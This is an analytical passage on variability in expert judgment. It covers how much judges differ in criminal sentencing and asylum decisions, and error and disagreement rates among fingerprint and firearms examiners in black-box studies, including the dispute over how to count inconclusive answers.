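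Partridge and Eldridge warn against treating one case as typical of a whole offence. Sentences in Case 2, a bank robbery, ran from five to 18 years, and Partridge and Eldridge say it would be an error to call that the judges' range for bank robbery. Another bank robbery, among the last ten cases in the same experiment, drew sentences from three to 20 years. The magazine strategy+business mistakenly presents the Case 2 range as what bank robbers in general can expect.

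Judges in the Eastern District of New York were probably somewhat harsher than the rest, and those in the four smaller districts somewhat more lenient, but judges within the same district differed from one another much more. Experience didn't reduce the disagreement either, since the 32 judges appointed by August 1968 disagreed about as much as the 18 appointed from July 1971 onwards.

For the last ten cases, the researchers randomly split the judges into two groups and gave the groups files that differed in one fact. The facts they varied included whether the probation office recommended a sentence, whether the defendant was addicted to heroin, whether he pleaded guilty, and whether his arrests had led to convictions. Convictions led to markedly heavier sentences in one case. None of the changes clearly brought the judges closer together, except possibly for young offenders who qualified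 for special treatment.

In Case 30, a jury had convicted a doctor of fraud or of transporting stolen securities, depending on the version of the case. The researchers asked the 47 judges how a guilty plea would have changed the sentence. Of these, 24 would have changed nothing and 19 would have reduced it. The judges clearly disagreed on principle, but settling that disagreement would have raised or lowered the sentences in that case without noticeably narrowing their range.

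### A national sample and sixteen invented offenders

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reported the first national experiment of this kind on federal judges. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers visited judges in their chambers and presented 16 short scenarios, each with seven facts. Six were the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, the amount of money, and whether he had pleaded guilty. The seventh was either whether he had injured someone with a weapon or whether he belonged to a criminal organisation.

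Each fact took one of two extreme values. For example, the offender had either no previous arrests or twelve arrests and four convictions for serious offences. The researchers balanced the combinations so that they could estimate the effect of each fact separately. Judges could impose any mixture of prison, supervision and fine. The interviewers asked for the sentence the offender should actually serve, so that judges' different assumptions about parole would not affect their answers.

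The researchers interviewed 264 judges, but their analysis of prison terms covers only 208, so accounts of the experiment differ on the number of judges. The article's tables confirm the smaller number for the analysis. For differences between judges, they give a sum of squares of 23,916 and a mean square of 116. The mean square is the sum of squares divided by one less than the number of judges, which comes to 115.5 for 208 judges and 91 for 264. Clancy and colleagues don't explain why 56 judges are missing, but the analysis compares every judge on every case, so they may have left out judges with incomplete answers. The same check suggests that the analysis of fines covers only about 170 judges.

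The table below shows how they divided the variance for each part of the sentence. The last column is an additional calculation of how much of the judges' disagreement comes from differences in their average severity.

| Part of the sentence | Differences between cases | Judges' average severity | Remainder | Severity as a share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or no prison | 37% | 10% | 53% | 16% |
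| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% | 39% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% | 56% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% | 40% |

Differences in judges' severity are level noise here. The remainder may be only partly pattern noise, because Clancy and colleagues describe it as a mixture. Part of it, they say, is disagreement between judges about particular cases. The rest would not be noise, because it comes from combinations of facts that change the sentence for every judge, as when a guilty plea helps an accomplice more than a ringleader.

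For prison terms, however, the published figures show that the remaining 34 percent contains no differences between cases that all the judges share, even those produced by combinations of facts. The sum of squares for cases is 15 times the mean square, and 16 cases can differ from each other in only 15 independent ways, so the figure for cases already includes all such differences. The 34 percent must all be disagreement between judges about particular cases, together with any passing influences on the day of the interview.

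Kahneman and colleagues later used this experiment to illustrate the split between level and pattern noise, and the split can be calculated in years from the tables. The average prison term was seven years. System noise was about 4.3 years, made up of 2.7 years of level noise and 3.4 years of pattern noise (the squares add up, as before). Kahneman and colleagues put the average difference between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years, but if sentences followed a normal distribution, noise of 4.3 years would imply a difference of about 4.9. Prison terms aren't normally distributed, because they can't fall below zero and a few are very long. Those few raise the standard deviation more than they raise the typical gap, so both figures may be right, but the article doesn't include the individual sentences needed to check.

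The judges' difference of 3.5 years is 50 percent of the average sentence of seven years, close to the 55 percent for underwriters. The comparison is loose because the underwriters' percentage is based on the average price of the same policy, while the judges' is based on the average sentence across all 16 cases.

### Why the judges differed

Most of the pattern noise in prison terms came from judges giving different weight to the same facts. Differences in how they ranked bank robbery against fraud account for 11.7 of the 34 points of pattern noise. Differences over the criminal record account for 4.8, and four other facts for smaller amounts. Together, the six facts account for 22.8 points. Chance would produce some of this even if all the judges had the same priorities, but the amount of variation the six facts leave unexplained suggests that at least 15 of the 22.8 points are systematic.

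The interviewers also asked judges what they hoped to achieve with some of the sentences. Their answers varied a great deal for the same offender. A majority named the same goal in only four of the 16 cases, which was deterring other people in three and rehabilitation in the fourth. In about half the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him usually gave the shortest. The judges stated their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been justifying their decision. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

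To explain level noise, the researchers tried to predict the average prison terms of 116 judges from their attitudes and backgrounds. Region, politics and attitudes to punishment together explained about 40 percent of the differences between judges. Judges in the South gave substantially longer terms, and judges who called themselves liberal gave shorter ones. The 40 percent is probably too high, because the method (stepwise regression) picks whichever variables happen to fit the sample best. Still, the result suggests that much of the difference in harshness reflects settled convictions.

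Clancy and colleagues combined prison, supervision and fine into a single severity score, and judges' averages account for 65 percent of the variance in it. This makes harshness look far more important than the table does, but the figure is a poor estimate of level noise in the sentences themselves because the score is based on each judge's own ratings of how severe various punishments are. Two judges who impose the same sentence get different scores if one of them rates all punishment as harsher. In a follow-up analysis, differences in those ratings accounted for 39 percent of the variance and actual leniency or harshness for 16 percent.

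### Harsh judges and unpredictable judges

Partridge and Eldridge concluded that consistently harsh or lenient judges contributed little to the disagreement in 1974. They took the 13 cases with the most usable sentences and ranked the 50 judges in each, from most to least severe. One judge was among the 11 or so most severe every time, with an average rank of 5.4. Only one other judge was consistently severe, and only one was consistently lenient. Judge 33 was more typical, ranking 27th on average, near the middle. This judge gave the second most severe sentence in one case and the most lenient in another.

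The average ranks of the middle group are close to what chance would produce. If judges' ranks had been random in every case, about 27 of the 50 judges would have had an average within three places of the midpoint, and 29 did. The judge with an average of 5.4 is very unlikely to have got it by luck, so there was some level noise, but it was concentrated in a few judges.

Splitting the variance of the 1974 ranks in the same way as that of the 1981 prison terms makes the two experiments roughly comparable. After correction for the limited number of cases, level noise (differences in how harsh judges are overall) makes up about 11 percent of the judges' disagreement in 1974 and about 35 percent in the 1981 national experiment. Case-by-case differences make up the larger part in both.

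Part of this difference comes from using ranks instead of years. Partridge and Eldridge had promised the judges confidentiality, and for individual judges they published only ranks, which can't be converted back into sentences. Ranks exaggerate small disagreements in mild cases. In one post office theft case, a judge who gave two years' probation instead of three fell about 20 places. The median sentence was probation in six of the 13 cases, so this must have happened often. In the 1981 experiment, by contrast, differences of several years in the most serious cases dominate the calculation.

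The cases differed too. The 1974 files ranged from perjury to heroin dealing and described real people's lives in full, so judges had plenty to weigh differently. The 1981 scenarios had two crimes and seven facts, which gave a judge fewer ways to be harsh in one case and lenient in another. This would reduce pattern noise and leave level noise much the same. The 1981 judges also came from the whole country rather than one group of neighbouring districts, and harsher sentencing in the South added to level noise.

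The "prison or no prison" row of the table fits this account fairly well. When Clancy and colleagues looked only at that choice, severity accounted for 16 percent of the disagreement, close to the 1974 figure. A judge who is slightly harsher than average will choose differently only in borderline cases, so the calculation counts much of that harshness as pattern noise. Whether an organisation appears to have a few harsh assessors or many idiosyncratic ones is therefore likely to depend on the scale it uses.

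Neither experiment repeated a case, so neither can separate a judge's stable views from the judge's inconsistency over time. The 4.3 years already includes that inconsistency, because a judge who was in a severe mood during the interview gave longer sentences. Nobody can tell how much of the 4.3 years it accounts for. Clancy and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they infer that they left it out and so understated the total.

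### Would real defendants bring judges closer together?

Judges in these studies never saw the defendant and their sentences had no consequences, so they may have been more careless or more extreme than they would be in court.

Partridge and Eldridge accept that meeting the defendant could change individual sentences, but doubt that it would narrow the range. A defendant who made a good impression would probably get a lower sentence from every judge. The range would shrink only if the defendant's manner softened the severe judges and hardened the lenient ones, which seems unlikely. They offer no data for this, but the reasoning is sensible. Meeting the defendant could equally increase disagreement, since one judge may see remorse where another sees insolence.

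A greater concern is that the judges' decisions had no real consequences. Some judges imposed sentences that the law did not allow, which suggests they were not paying full attention. In the first 20 cases, 37 of 972 responses were unlawful or too ambiguous to use. Judges may also find it easier to follow an inclination to be tough when there is no family to hurt, or an inclination to take a chance on probation when there is no future victim.

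The researchers tested whether a lack of care had exaggerated the judges' disagreement. They reasoned that a judge who had handled many similar cases would need less care to reach his usual answer. They picked eight cases with offences common in nearly every district, and kept only the judges appointed before 1969. Those judges disagreed about as much as the full group, and sentences in Case 1 still ranged from three to 20 years. The researchers conclude that any exaggeration is not very strong. The test is indirect because it measures familiarity and the objection concerns effort, and a judge may skim a file even when the crime is familiar.

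Other features of the experiment probably made judges look more consistent than they are. They all read the same report by the same fictitious probation officer, but in real courts different officers write up similar defendants differently, which also affects the sentences. One feature had the opposite effect, because judges in the Eastern District normally discussed each sentence with two colleagues first, and the researchers did not reproduce those discussions. Researchers cannot directly measure how much judges disagree in real cases because each defendant gets only one sentence, so they have to turn to court records.

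The objection about thin files applies much more to the 1981 experiment, where a judge had seven facts. Judges may have filled the gaps with different assumptions about the offender, and more information might have removed some of the disagreement. Clancy and colleagues reply that earlier studies of sentencing and parole found that decision-makers rely on no more than about five factors. They also asked each judge how much various facts should affect a sentence, and the answers correlated strongly with the judge's sentences, in some cases above 0.9. They then compared their results with a study of actual federal sentences. The four factors that both studies covered had the same order of importance for bank robbery, and for fraud only age was out of place.

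These replies do not show that the spread between judges was realistic. The high correlations show that judges answered consistently within one interview of about 90 minutes, and the match with real sentences shows that judges on average weighed the facts realistically. In a footnote, Clancy and colleagues call their figures indicators of disagreement, not precise measures of disparity in real sentences. The 45 percent for differences between cases should also be treated with caution, because the researchers chose extreme facts, which make cases differ more.

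The 1974 experiment gives a better answer than the 1981 article does to the objection that judges disagree because the files tell them too little. The judges had complete reports of the kind they used every day, and they could decline to pass sentence and ask for more information. In the first 20 cases they did so in only 34 of 972 responses, and more than half of those concerned two cases or the defendant's drug addiction. The judges who thought they had enough information still disagreed widely.

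Underwriters and claims adjusters often see only a file in real life, so the objection that the customers existed only on paper has less force against the insurer's audit. The underwriters still had no money at stake, though. In practice, an underwriter might also check an unusual price with a colleague before quoting it, and outsiders can't tell whether the audit allowed for that.

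## Forensic examiners given comparisons with known answers

The studies of judges and underwriters could measure noise but not bias, because nobody knew the right answers. Researchers can check the judgments of forensic examiners in tests. An examiner compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person and decides whether the same finger left both. Nobody in the laboratory knows the answer in a real case, but researchers know it when they collect both prints themselves under controlled conditions.

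Researchers call these tests black-box studies because they record the examiner's answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. An FBI review committee recommended such research after a laboratory error involving a fingerprint in the 2004 Madrid bombing. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology suggested using this design for forensic comparison in general, according to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*. The council wanted evidence that a method is accurate, repeatable and reproducible. Repeatability is agreement between an examiner's judgments of the same case at different times, and reproducibility is agreement between different examiners.

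### The first large fingerprint test

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 working examiners on 744 pairs of prints, 520 with both prints from the same finger and 224 with prints from different fingers. Each examiner received about 100 pairs, so an average of 23 examiners judged each pair.

The test followed the normal steps of the job. The examiner first saw only the crime-scene print and decided whether it was clear enough to use. If the examiner answered "no value", the software moved on to the next pair. Otherwise it displayed the clean print, and the examiner chose one of three answers:

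- **Identification:** the same finger left both prints.
- **Exclusion:** different fingers left them.
- **Inconclusive:** the prints don't support either conclusion.

The researchers made the pairs difficult by searching an FBI database covering more than 58 million people for similar prints from different fingers, and by deliberately including poor crime-scene prints. Examiners had several weeks but could not return to an earlier pair. In their own laboratories a second examiner would check every identification, but the test did not include that step.

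Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1 percent. They made false exclusions in 7.5 percent of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, although 65 percent had said they were unaware of having made one since their training.

Examiners also often disagreed with each other. When two examiners both reached a firm conclusion about prints from the same finger, they contradicted each other 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.23 percent for prints from different fingers. Much more often, one examiner reached a conclusion and another did not. Of all the answers on same-finger pairs, 23 percent were something other than an identification even though at least one other examiner had correctly identified the pair.

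Some of this was level noise. Individual examiners reached a firm conclusion on between 15 and 64 percent of same-finger pairs, and between 7 and 96 percent of different-finger pairs. Each examiner saw a different random selection of pairs, so even identical examiners would have varied somewhat. By a rough calculation from the number of pairs each examiner saw, the random selection accounts for about a third of the variance. The rest may reflect differences in skill, since better examiners can get more out of a poor print, or in willingness to risk a mistake.

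Examiners can disagree often and still make few false identifications if they demand much more evidence for an identification than for any other answer. Prints from different fingers mostly fall far short of that standard, so examiners with somewhat different standards still reject them. A middling print from the right finger falls close to the standard, so examiners disagree about it.

### The same examiners seven months later

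Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the original participants after about seven months (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). Each examiner judged 25 pairs from the first test without being told that they had seen the prints before. They repeated 89 percent of their identifications and 90 percent of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive."

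Examiners had also rated how difficult each comparison was, and their ratings predicted how stable the answer would be:

| First answer | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification, difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, difficult | 70% | 50% |

Examiners were not much more consistent with themselves than with each other. When they judged the same pair of prints from different fingers twice, their two answers differed 14 percent of the time, about 70 percent as often as the answers of two different examiners. If an exclusion counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, occasion noise² is half the average squared gap between one examiner's two answers, and system noise² is half the average squared gap between two examiners' answers. Occasion noise² was therefore about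 70 percent of system noise² on these pairs, or more if some examiners recognised the prints and repeated their earlier answers.

Examiners mostly changed their minds about pairs on which they had originally disagreed. In the first test, all the examiners had agreed about whether to make an identification on 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs that were later retested. Examiners changed their minds on only two of those 257, against 44 of the other 132. The length of time between tests made little difference. Some examiners had seen the same crime-scene print twice within the first test, typically a week apart, and they repeated their decision about whether it could support an identification 92 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent after seven months. Ulery and colleagues conclude that much of the variation arises because examiners must give a categorical answer to borderline evidence.

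Examiners repeated none of the four false identifications on which they were retested, and no other examiner had made any of them in the first test. Examiners who were retested on false exclusions repeated 68 of 226, or 30 percent. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same false exclusion 19 percent of the time. A colleague is more likely than the original examiner to catch a false exclusion, partly because some examiners make a disproportionate share of them.

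### A larger database, and a new test

The FBI's newer search system can find more similar-looking prints from different fingers than the system behind the 2011 test, which might increase the risk of a false identification. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested this with 156 examiners and 300 pairs of prints in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. Each examiner was assigned 20 same-finger and 80 different-finger pairs, without knowing the proportions.

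False identifications made up 0.2 percent of all answers on different-finger pairs, and false exclusions 4.2 percent of those on same-finger pairs. These percentages include the "no value" answers, which the 2011 rates leave out. Without them, the false exclusion rate is about 5 percent, somewhat below the 7.5 percent of 2011. The researchers found no evidence that the rate of false identifications had risen. Again, no two examiners made the same false identification, but for 15 percent of false exclusions, a second examiner made the same error.

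One participant made most of the false identifications. Without that person, the false identification rate would have been roughly 0.1 percent or lower. A profession's measured error rate can therefore depend heavily on who takes part, even when a study collects more than 11,000 answers about pairs of prints from different fingers.

### Bullets and cartridge cases

Marks on fired ammunition can be harder to read than fingerprints. A gun leaves fine scratches on the bullet and the cartridge case, the metal shell it ejects. The examiner first checks features that all guns of one model share, then compares the microscopic marks that might come from one particular gun.

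Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report the accuracy results of a study by the FBI and Ames Laboratory in which 173 examiners in 41 states made 4,320 comparisons of bullets and 4,320 of cartridge cases. Each comparison set had one questioned item and two reference items fired from a single gun, and the questioned item came from that gun in about a third of the sets. The researchers chose many guns made one after another, whose marks are likely to be similar, and steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly.

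Firearms examiners have three grades of inconclusive. One leans towards the same gun, one leans towards a different gun, and one leans neither way. This table combines them:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 76.6% | 20.5% | 2.9% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 65.5% | 33.8% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 74.4% | 23.9% | 1.8% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 50.6% | 48.5% |

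Errors were again rare and concentrated among a minority of examiners. About 80 percent of the examiners made none on bullets, and six of the 173 made 33 of the 112 errors in the whole accuracy test. Because examiners differed so much, Monson and colleagues estimated the error rates with a model that gives each examiner a separate chance of error. The model's estimate of the false identification rate for bullets is 0.66 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.31 to 1.42 percent.

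Examiners disagreed far more about whether a bullet could support any conclusion. In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) reanalysed the bullet data and found that some examiners never gave a non-committal answer while others gave one more than 90 percent of the time. For most of the bullet sets, between 25 and 75 percent of the examiners who saw the set were non-committal. By the formula for disagreement at a yes/no threshold, if two randomly chosen examiners judged such a set, one would give a firm answer and the other a non-committal one 38 to 50 percent of the time.

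Some of that disagreement comes from laboratory policy rather than judgment. For 7 percent of the examiners, policy did not allow an elimination based on the microscopic marks alone, so they had to answer "inconclusive" for bullets from two guns of the same model, however different the scratches looked. These policy differences still matter to a suspect, because the same bullet could clear him in one city but not in another.

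### When most examiners are wrong

Without the true answers, an investigator would have to treat the majority view as correct. That would have worked fairly well for the six pairs that were falsely identified as matches in 2011. A large majority of examiners correctly excluded five of them, and most answered "inconclusive" on the sixth.

Comparing examiners' answers with one another would have missed some of the false exclusions. For one same-finger pair, 15 of 18 examiners said the prints came from different fingers, and none made the correct identification. The clean print was badly distorted, which led them to the same mistake. An investigator who had only the examiners' answers would have recorded good agreement. In the error equation, this pair has little noise and a large bias.

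Monson and colleagues describe a study in which 226 examiners compared palm prints. In 45 instances, an examiner made an identification where the consensus was an exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. An organisation that judged examiners by their agreement with colleagues would have marked down the correct examiner in those 36 instances.

A second examiner working independently would probably have caught every false identification in the two fingerprint tests, but would have missed many false exclusions, because those errors depend more on the prints than on the examiner.

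### How to count an inconclusive answer

Knowing the true origin of a print or bullet shows whether an identification was right, but not whether "inconclusive" was right, because two bullets may come from the same gun and still carry too few marks to show it. Researchers usually count inconclusives in the total number of comparisons but never as errors, which gives the same error rate as counting them as correct. This choice affects the error rate a great deal. In the table below, the fingerprint rates are Luby and Kadane's, and the bullet rates are calculated from counts published by Monson and colleagues.

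| Error rate if inconclusives are | Counted as correct | Left out | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 14% | 55% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Bullets, same gun | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues defend the usual method. They argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about where the bullet came from, so the answer can't be false. Fired bullets often arrive damaged, corroded or poorly marked, and an examiner who admits that the marks are insufficient is doing the job properly. Monson and colleagues also think it is misleading to add inconclusives to false identifications, because an inconclusive answer doesn't incriminate anyone.

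If inconclusive answers don't count as errors, an examiner could score perfectly by answering "inconclusive" to everything. Examiners know they are taking a test, and a cautious answer doesn't lower their score. In its critique of the proficiency tests that firearms examiners take, *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that every answer should be scored. Almost half of the answers in one such test were inconclusive. The examiners' professional association accepts that an inconclusive answer is sometimes inappropriate, but its report gives no criteria for deciding when.

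Counting every inconclusive as an error overstates examiners' mistakes, because it blames them for the researchers' choice of material. Ulery and colleagues deliberately included bad prints, and no competent examiner would reach a conclusion on the worst of them. Leaving inconclusives out can also give absurd results. Luby and Kadane looked separately at firearms examiners who never concluded from microscopic marks that bullets came from different guns. When these examiners compared bullets that did come from different guns, their only conclusive answers were false identifications, so their error rate was 100 percent. It was 0.4 percent under the usual method, which includes inconclusives in the total but doesn't count them as errors.

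Luby and Kadane propose dividing the blame according to the pattern of answers. Suppose eight examiners judge the same four items and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, the answers reflect those two people. If all eight examiners were inconclusive on the same item and on no other, the answers reflect the item. The share they attribute to examiners is

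examiner share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

where each variance is the spread in the rate of inconclusive answers, across examiners or across items.

This is a sensible way to separate overcautious examiners from poor evidence, but in its simple form it measures only level noise. Suppose each of the eight examiners answers "inconclusive" on exactly one of the four items, and each item gets two of these answers. Every examiner then has the same rate, and so does every item, so both variances are zero and the formula gives no result, even though the examiners disagree about all four items. Luby and Kadane acknowledge that their method can behave oddly in extreme cases, and they also fit a fuller model of the kind used for standardised tests. In *‘Inconclusives’*, a commentary on their paper, Biedermann (2026) treats an examiner's share of inconclusive answers as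 a description of how assertive the examiner is, which avoids calling the answers right or wrong.

Inconclusive answers are also evidence, though they favored opposite conclusions in the fingerprint and bullet tests. In the 2011 fingerprint test, non-committal answers were 2.2 times as common for the same finger as for different fingers, mainly because the same-finger pairs included more poor prints. For bullets, inconclusive answers were only a third as common for the same gun as for different guns. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, which reports a test of 228 examiners, also found them more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns. In these tests, an inconclusive answer about a bullet was therefore mild evidence for the defendant, though a jury may take it as neutral or even as a near match.

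A court may care most about the chance that an identification is wrong. Inconclusive answers don't affect this figure. In the FBI–Ames test, 20 of the examiners' 1,096 bullet identifications were false, or 1.8 percent. The figure depends on how many of the pairs really match. At the same rates of true and false identification, 0.9 percent of identifications would be false if half the bullets came from the suspect's gun, and 7.6 percent if only one in ten did.

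People often confuse the share of identifications that are wrong with the false identification rate, which is the share of different-finger comparisons that end in a false identification. An article by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes the 0.1 percent false identification rate from 2011 as one wrong answer in every 1,000 identifications. About 0.2 percent of the identifications were wrong in that test, where 68 percent of the decisions concerned prints from the same finger. The two rates are close here but could differ widely in a laboratory where few of the prints match.

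Much of the dispute over inconclusives is about a single headline rate, but no single rate can answer all these questions. Readers can calculate the rate they need from a full table of answers, such as the one Monson and colleagues published. The table won't settle how often examiners *should* reach a conclusion, because that depends on how a legal system weighs a missed match against a false one.

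### Volunteers and missing answers

Most participants in these studies volunteered, and all knew they were taking a test. According to Undark (2026), critics worry that examiners may behave differently under those conditions, and that the low error rates may not carry over to daily work. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that the usual way of recruiting examiners produces unrepresentative samples. It also criticises the studies for ignoring high rates of missing answers, and finds that in some cases these flaws make error rates look lower than they are.

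In the FBI–Ames study, 256 examiners expressed interest but only 173 took part, and many of those returned fewer comparisons than others. If weaker or busier examiners dropped out, the error rate would be too low. Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that volunteers perform better. They add that any extra care participants took should be offset by the lack of a second examiner to catch mistakes, but they describe this offset as an assumption of their design and offer no data for it.

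The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who withdrew and those who stayed, but its test doesn't compare how often each group was wrong. It compares the mix of false identifications and false eliminations in each group (none and six for those who withdrew, ten and 27 for those who stayed), which gives the published probability of 0.309. The same table gives six errors in 345 comparisons for those who withdrew and 37 in 690 for those who stayed, or 1.7 against 5.4 percent. That would suggest that the examiners who withdrew were more accurate. However, these counts cover only a quarter of the bullet comparisons and half of the false identifications, and the paper doesn't explain why, so they can't settle the question.

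The fingerprint retest offers a little more evidence against the idea that the keenest participants are the best. The 72 examiners who came back had a higher false exclusion rate in the first test than the others, 8.8 percent against 6.4 percent. In the 2025 study, examiners did not submit about 9 percent of the assigned answers. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that examiners could not skip or reorder the comparisons. An examiner therefore could not pass over a hard pair and continue, but might still have stopped on reaching one.

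Some statisticians think such problems invalidate the studies, at least for firearms. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) concludes that no study in its review can establish that the field is scientifically valid, and that examiners' error rates remain unknown. This criticism weakens precise figures such as 0.66 percent more than it weakens the finding that examiners disagree. If volunteers taking extra care disagree about the same bullet, their colleagues probably disagree at least as often in their everyday work.

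A better test would look like an ordinary case to the examiners. Ulery and colleagues considered testing fingerprint examiners this way, but thought it impractical across many agencies with different procedures, especially for physical evidence with a documented chain of custody. A single laboratory can do it more easily, and Undark describes disguised tests of firearms examiners at a laboratory in Houston.

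## Court records: asylum and sentencing judges with randomly assigned cases

Judges deciding real cases don't know that a researcher will later compare their decisions, so court records avoid the problem that people may behave differently in a test. But each case goes to only one judge, so nobody can see what a second judge would have done with it. Researchers can get around this in the many courts that assign cases at random. If a clerk randomly divides several hundred cases between two judges in the same courthouse, each judge gets about the same mix of serious and minor cases. A lasting difference between their average decisions must then come from the judges.

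Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, trace this method to 1933. They illustrate it with a court that has a Judge Harsh and a Judge Lenient, dividing the gap between the two judges' average sentences by the court's average. If Harsh averages 36 months and Lenient 30, the gap is six months, or 18 percent of the court's average of 33.

### What averages reveal and what they hide

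The gap between Harsh and Lenient is level noise. Pattern noise mostly disappears from the averages. Judges Smith and Jones, who ranked fraud and burglary in opposite order but both averaged four years, would have the same average sentence in court records if the clerk assigned them equal numbers of fraud and burglary cases. Passing influences, such as a judge's mood or the order of the day's cases, also mostly average out.

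In *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) call the differences in judges' averages, or level noise, the "tip of the iceberg". In experiments from 1974 and 1981, many judges sentenced the same defendants on paper. Level noise made up about 11 percent of the judges' squared disagreement in the first and about 35 percent in the second. If judges behave similarly in court, level noise is between a third and three-fifths of the total noise, taking the square roots of those shares.

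Yes/no decisions have the same limitation, because the gap between two judges' grant rates shows only the smallest possible amount of disagreement. Suppose one judge grants 20 percent of applications and another grants 60 percent. If both had decided all the applications, they would have disagreed on at least 40 percent and possibly as many as 80 percent. Two judges who each grant half of their applications might agree on every one or on none.

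This lower bound is reliable only if each judge has decided enough cases. A judge with 80 defendants may have drawn several who deserved very long sentences. Anderson and colleagues used real sentences from 1986–87 to simulate judges who all sentence alike, and the average gap between two of them was still about 24 percent. The gap in the actual records was 31 percent, so chance could account for much of it. They then fitted a statistical model that gives less weight to extreme averages from small caseloads, and estimated the true gap at 17 percent.

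### When the lottery isn't random

Some federal clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes shuffled in the dark or sealed with wax to prevent tampering. Others pulled envelopes from a spinning drum, and many courts adopted software to assign cases in the 1990s. Some courts did not use a lottery, and those that did made exceptions.

To check that cases were assigned randomly, Anderson and colleagues interviewed court clerks and tested whether each judge in an office had received roughly the same mix of four case types (drugs, violence and weapons, fraud and embezzlement, and everything else). They dropped 23 offices that failed this test, including all four where the interviews had revealed non-random assignment. They kept 26 offices and 77,201 cases, about 27 percent of all federal criminal cases in the period. Three earlier studies, including a draft of Hofer and colleagues'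 paper, had covered 13 districts, and only three of those districts met Anderson and colleagues' standard.

The immigration courts, which decide whether people may stay in the United States, have similar exceptions. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, explain that a computer assigns most new cases, but administrators sometimes intervene to even out the workload. A case that returns to the court usually goes back to its first judge, and some courts send all cases of unaccompanied children to one judge. Judges at detention centres mainly hear detainees' cases, so the researchers left out the detention courts in Miami and New York when they compared judges within those cities.

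Events after cases are assigned can also distort a comparison between judges. If one judge dismisses weak prosecutions and another lets them proceed to conviction, their convicted defendants will differ, even though they were assigned similar cases. Anderson and colleagues therefore included every assigned case and counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero months. A comparison of asylum grant rates has a similar weakness if it covers only decided cases, because applicants assigned to a strict judge may be more likely to give up before a decision.

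### Asylum judges in the same courthouse

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared judges on 78,459 asylum decisions made from January 2000 to August 2004 about applicants from 15 countries whose nationals often win asylum. Within each large court, they also compared judges on applicants of a single nationality, which removes differences in where the applicants came from. The table shows the judges with the lowest and highest grant rates among those who decided at least 50 such cases.

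| Court and applicants | Lowest judge | Court average | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |

If the same Colombian applicants had been assigned to both the Miami judge with the highest grant rate and the one with the lowest, the two would have disagreed about at least 83 percent of them. Chance differences in the cases each judge received can't explain gaps of this size. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases. With that many cases, a judge's grant rate would usually fall within about nine points of the court's 36 percent if only chance were involved. One judge's rate was 27 points below the court's, and the other's was 45 points above.

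These are the most extreme judges in each court, so two typical judges would disagree less. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also counted the judges whose grant rate was more than 50 percent above or below the court's average. For Colombians in Miami, half of the judges met that test, with a rate below 15 or above 45 percent. For Albanians in New York, only 14 percent did, but the average there was 67 percent, so a lenient judge would have needed a grant rate above 100 percent to count.

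Because the records contain no correct answers, they can show noise but not bias. A judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding cases fairly in a court where most colleagues are too strict, so the researchers don't claim that the outlying judges are wrong.

Asylum officers, who interview many applicants before a case reaches a judge, provide some evidence of pattern noise. In one regional office, about one officer in 11 had a grant rate more than 50 percent away from the office's average for all the selected nationalities together. For Indian applicants alone, 15 of 39 officers did, and grant rates ranged from 3 to 88 percent. The officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud there was among Indian applicants, while agreeing more closely about other countries. Part of the contrast may come from the measure, because fewer officers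 tend to be that far from the average when the average is high. This office granted asylum in 39 percent of Indian cases but 72 percent of Chinese ones.

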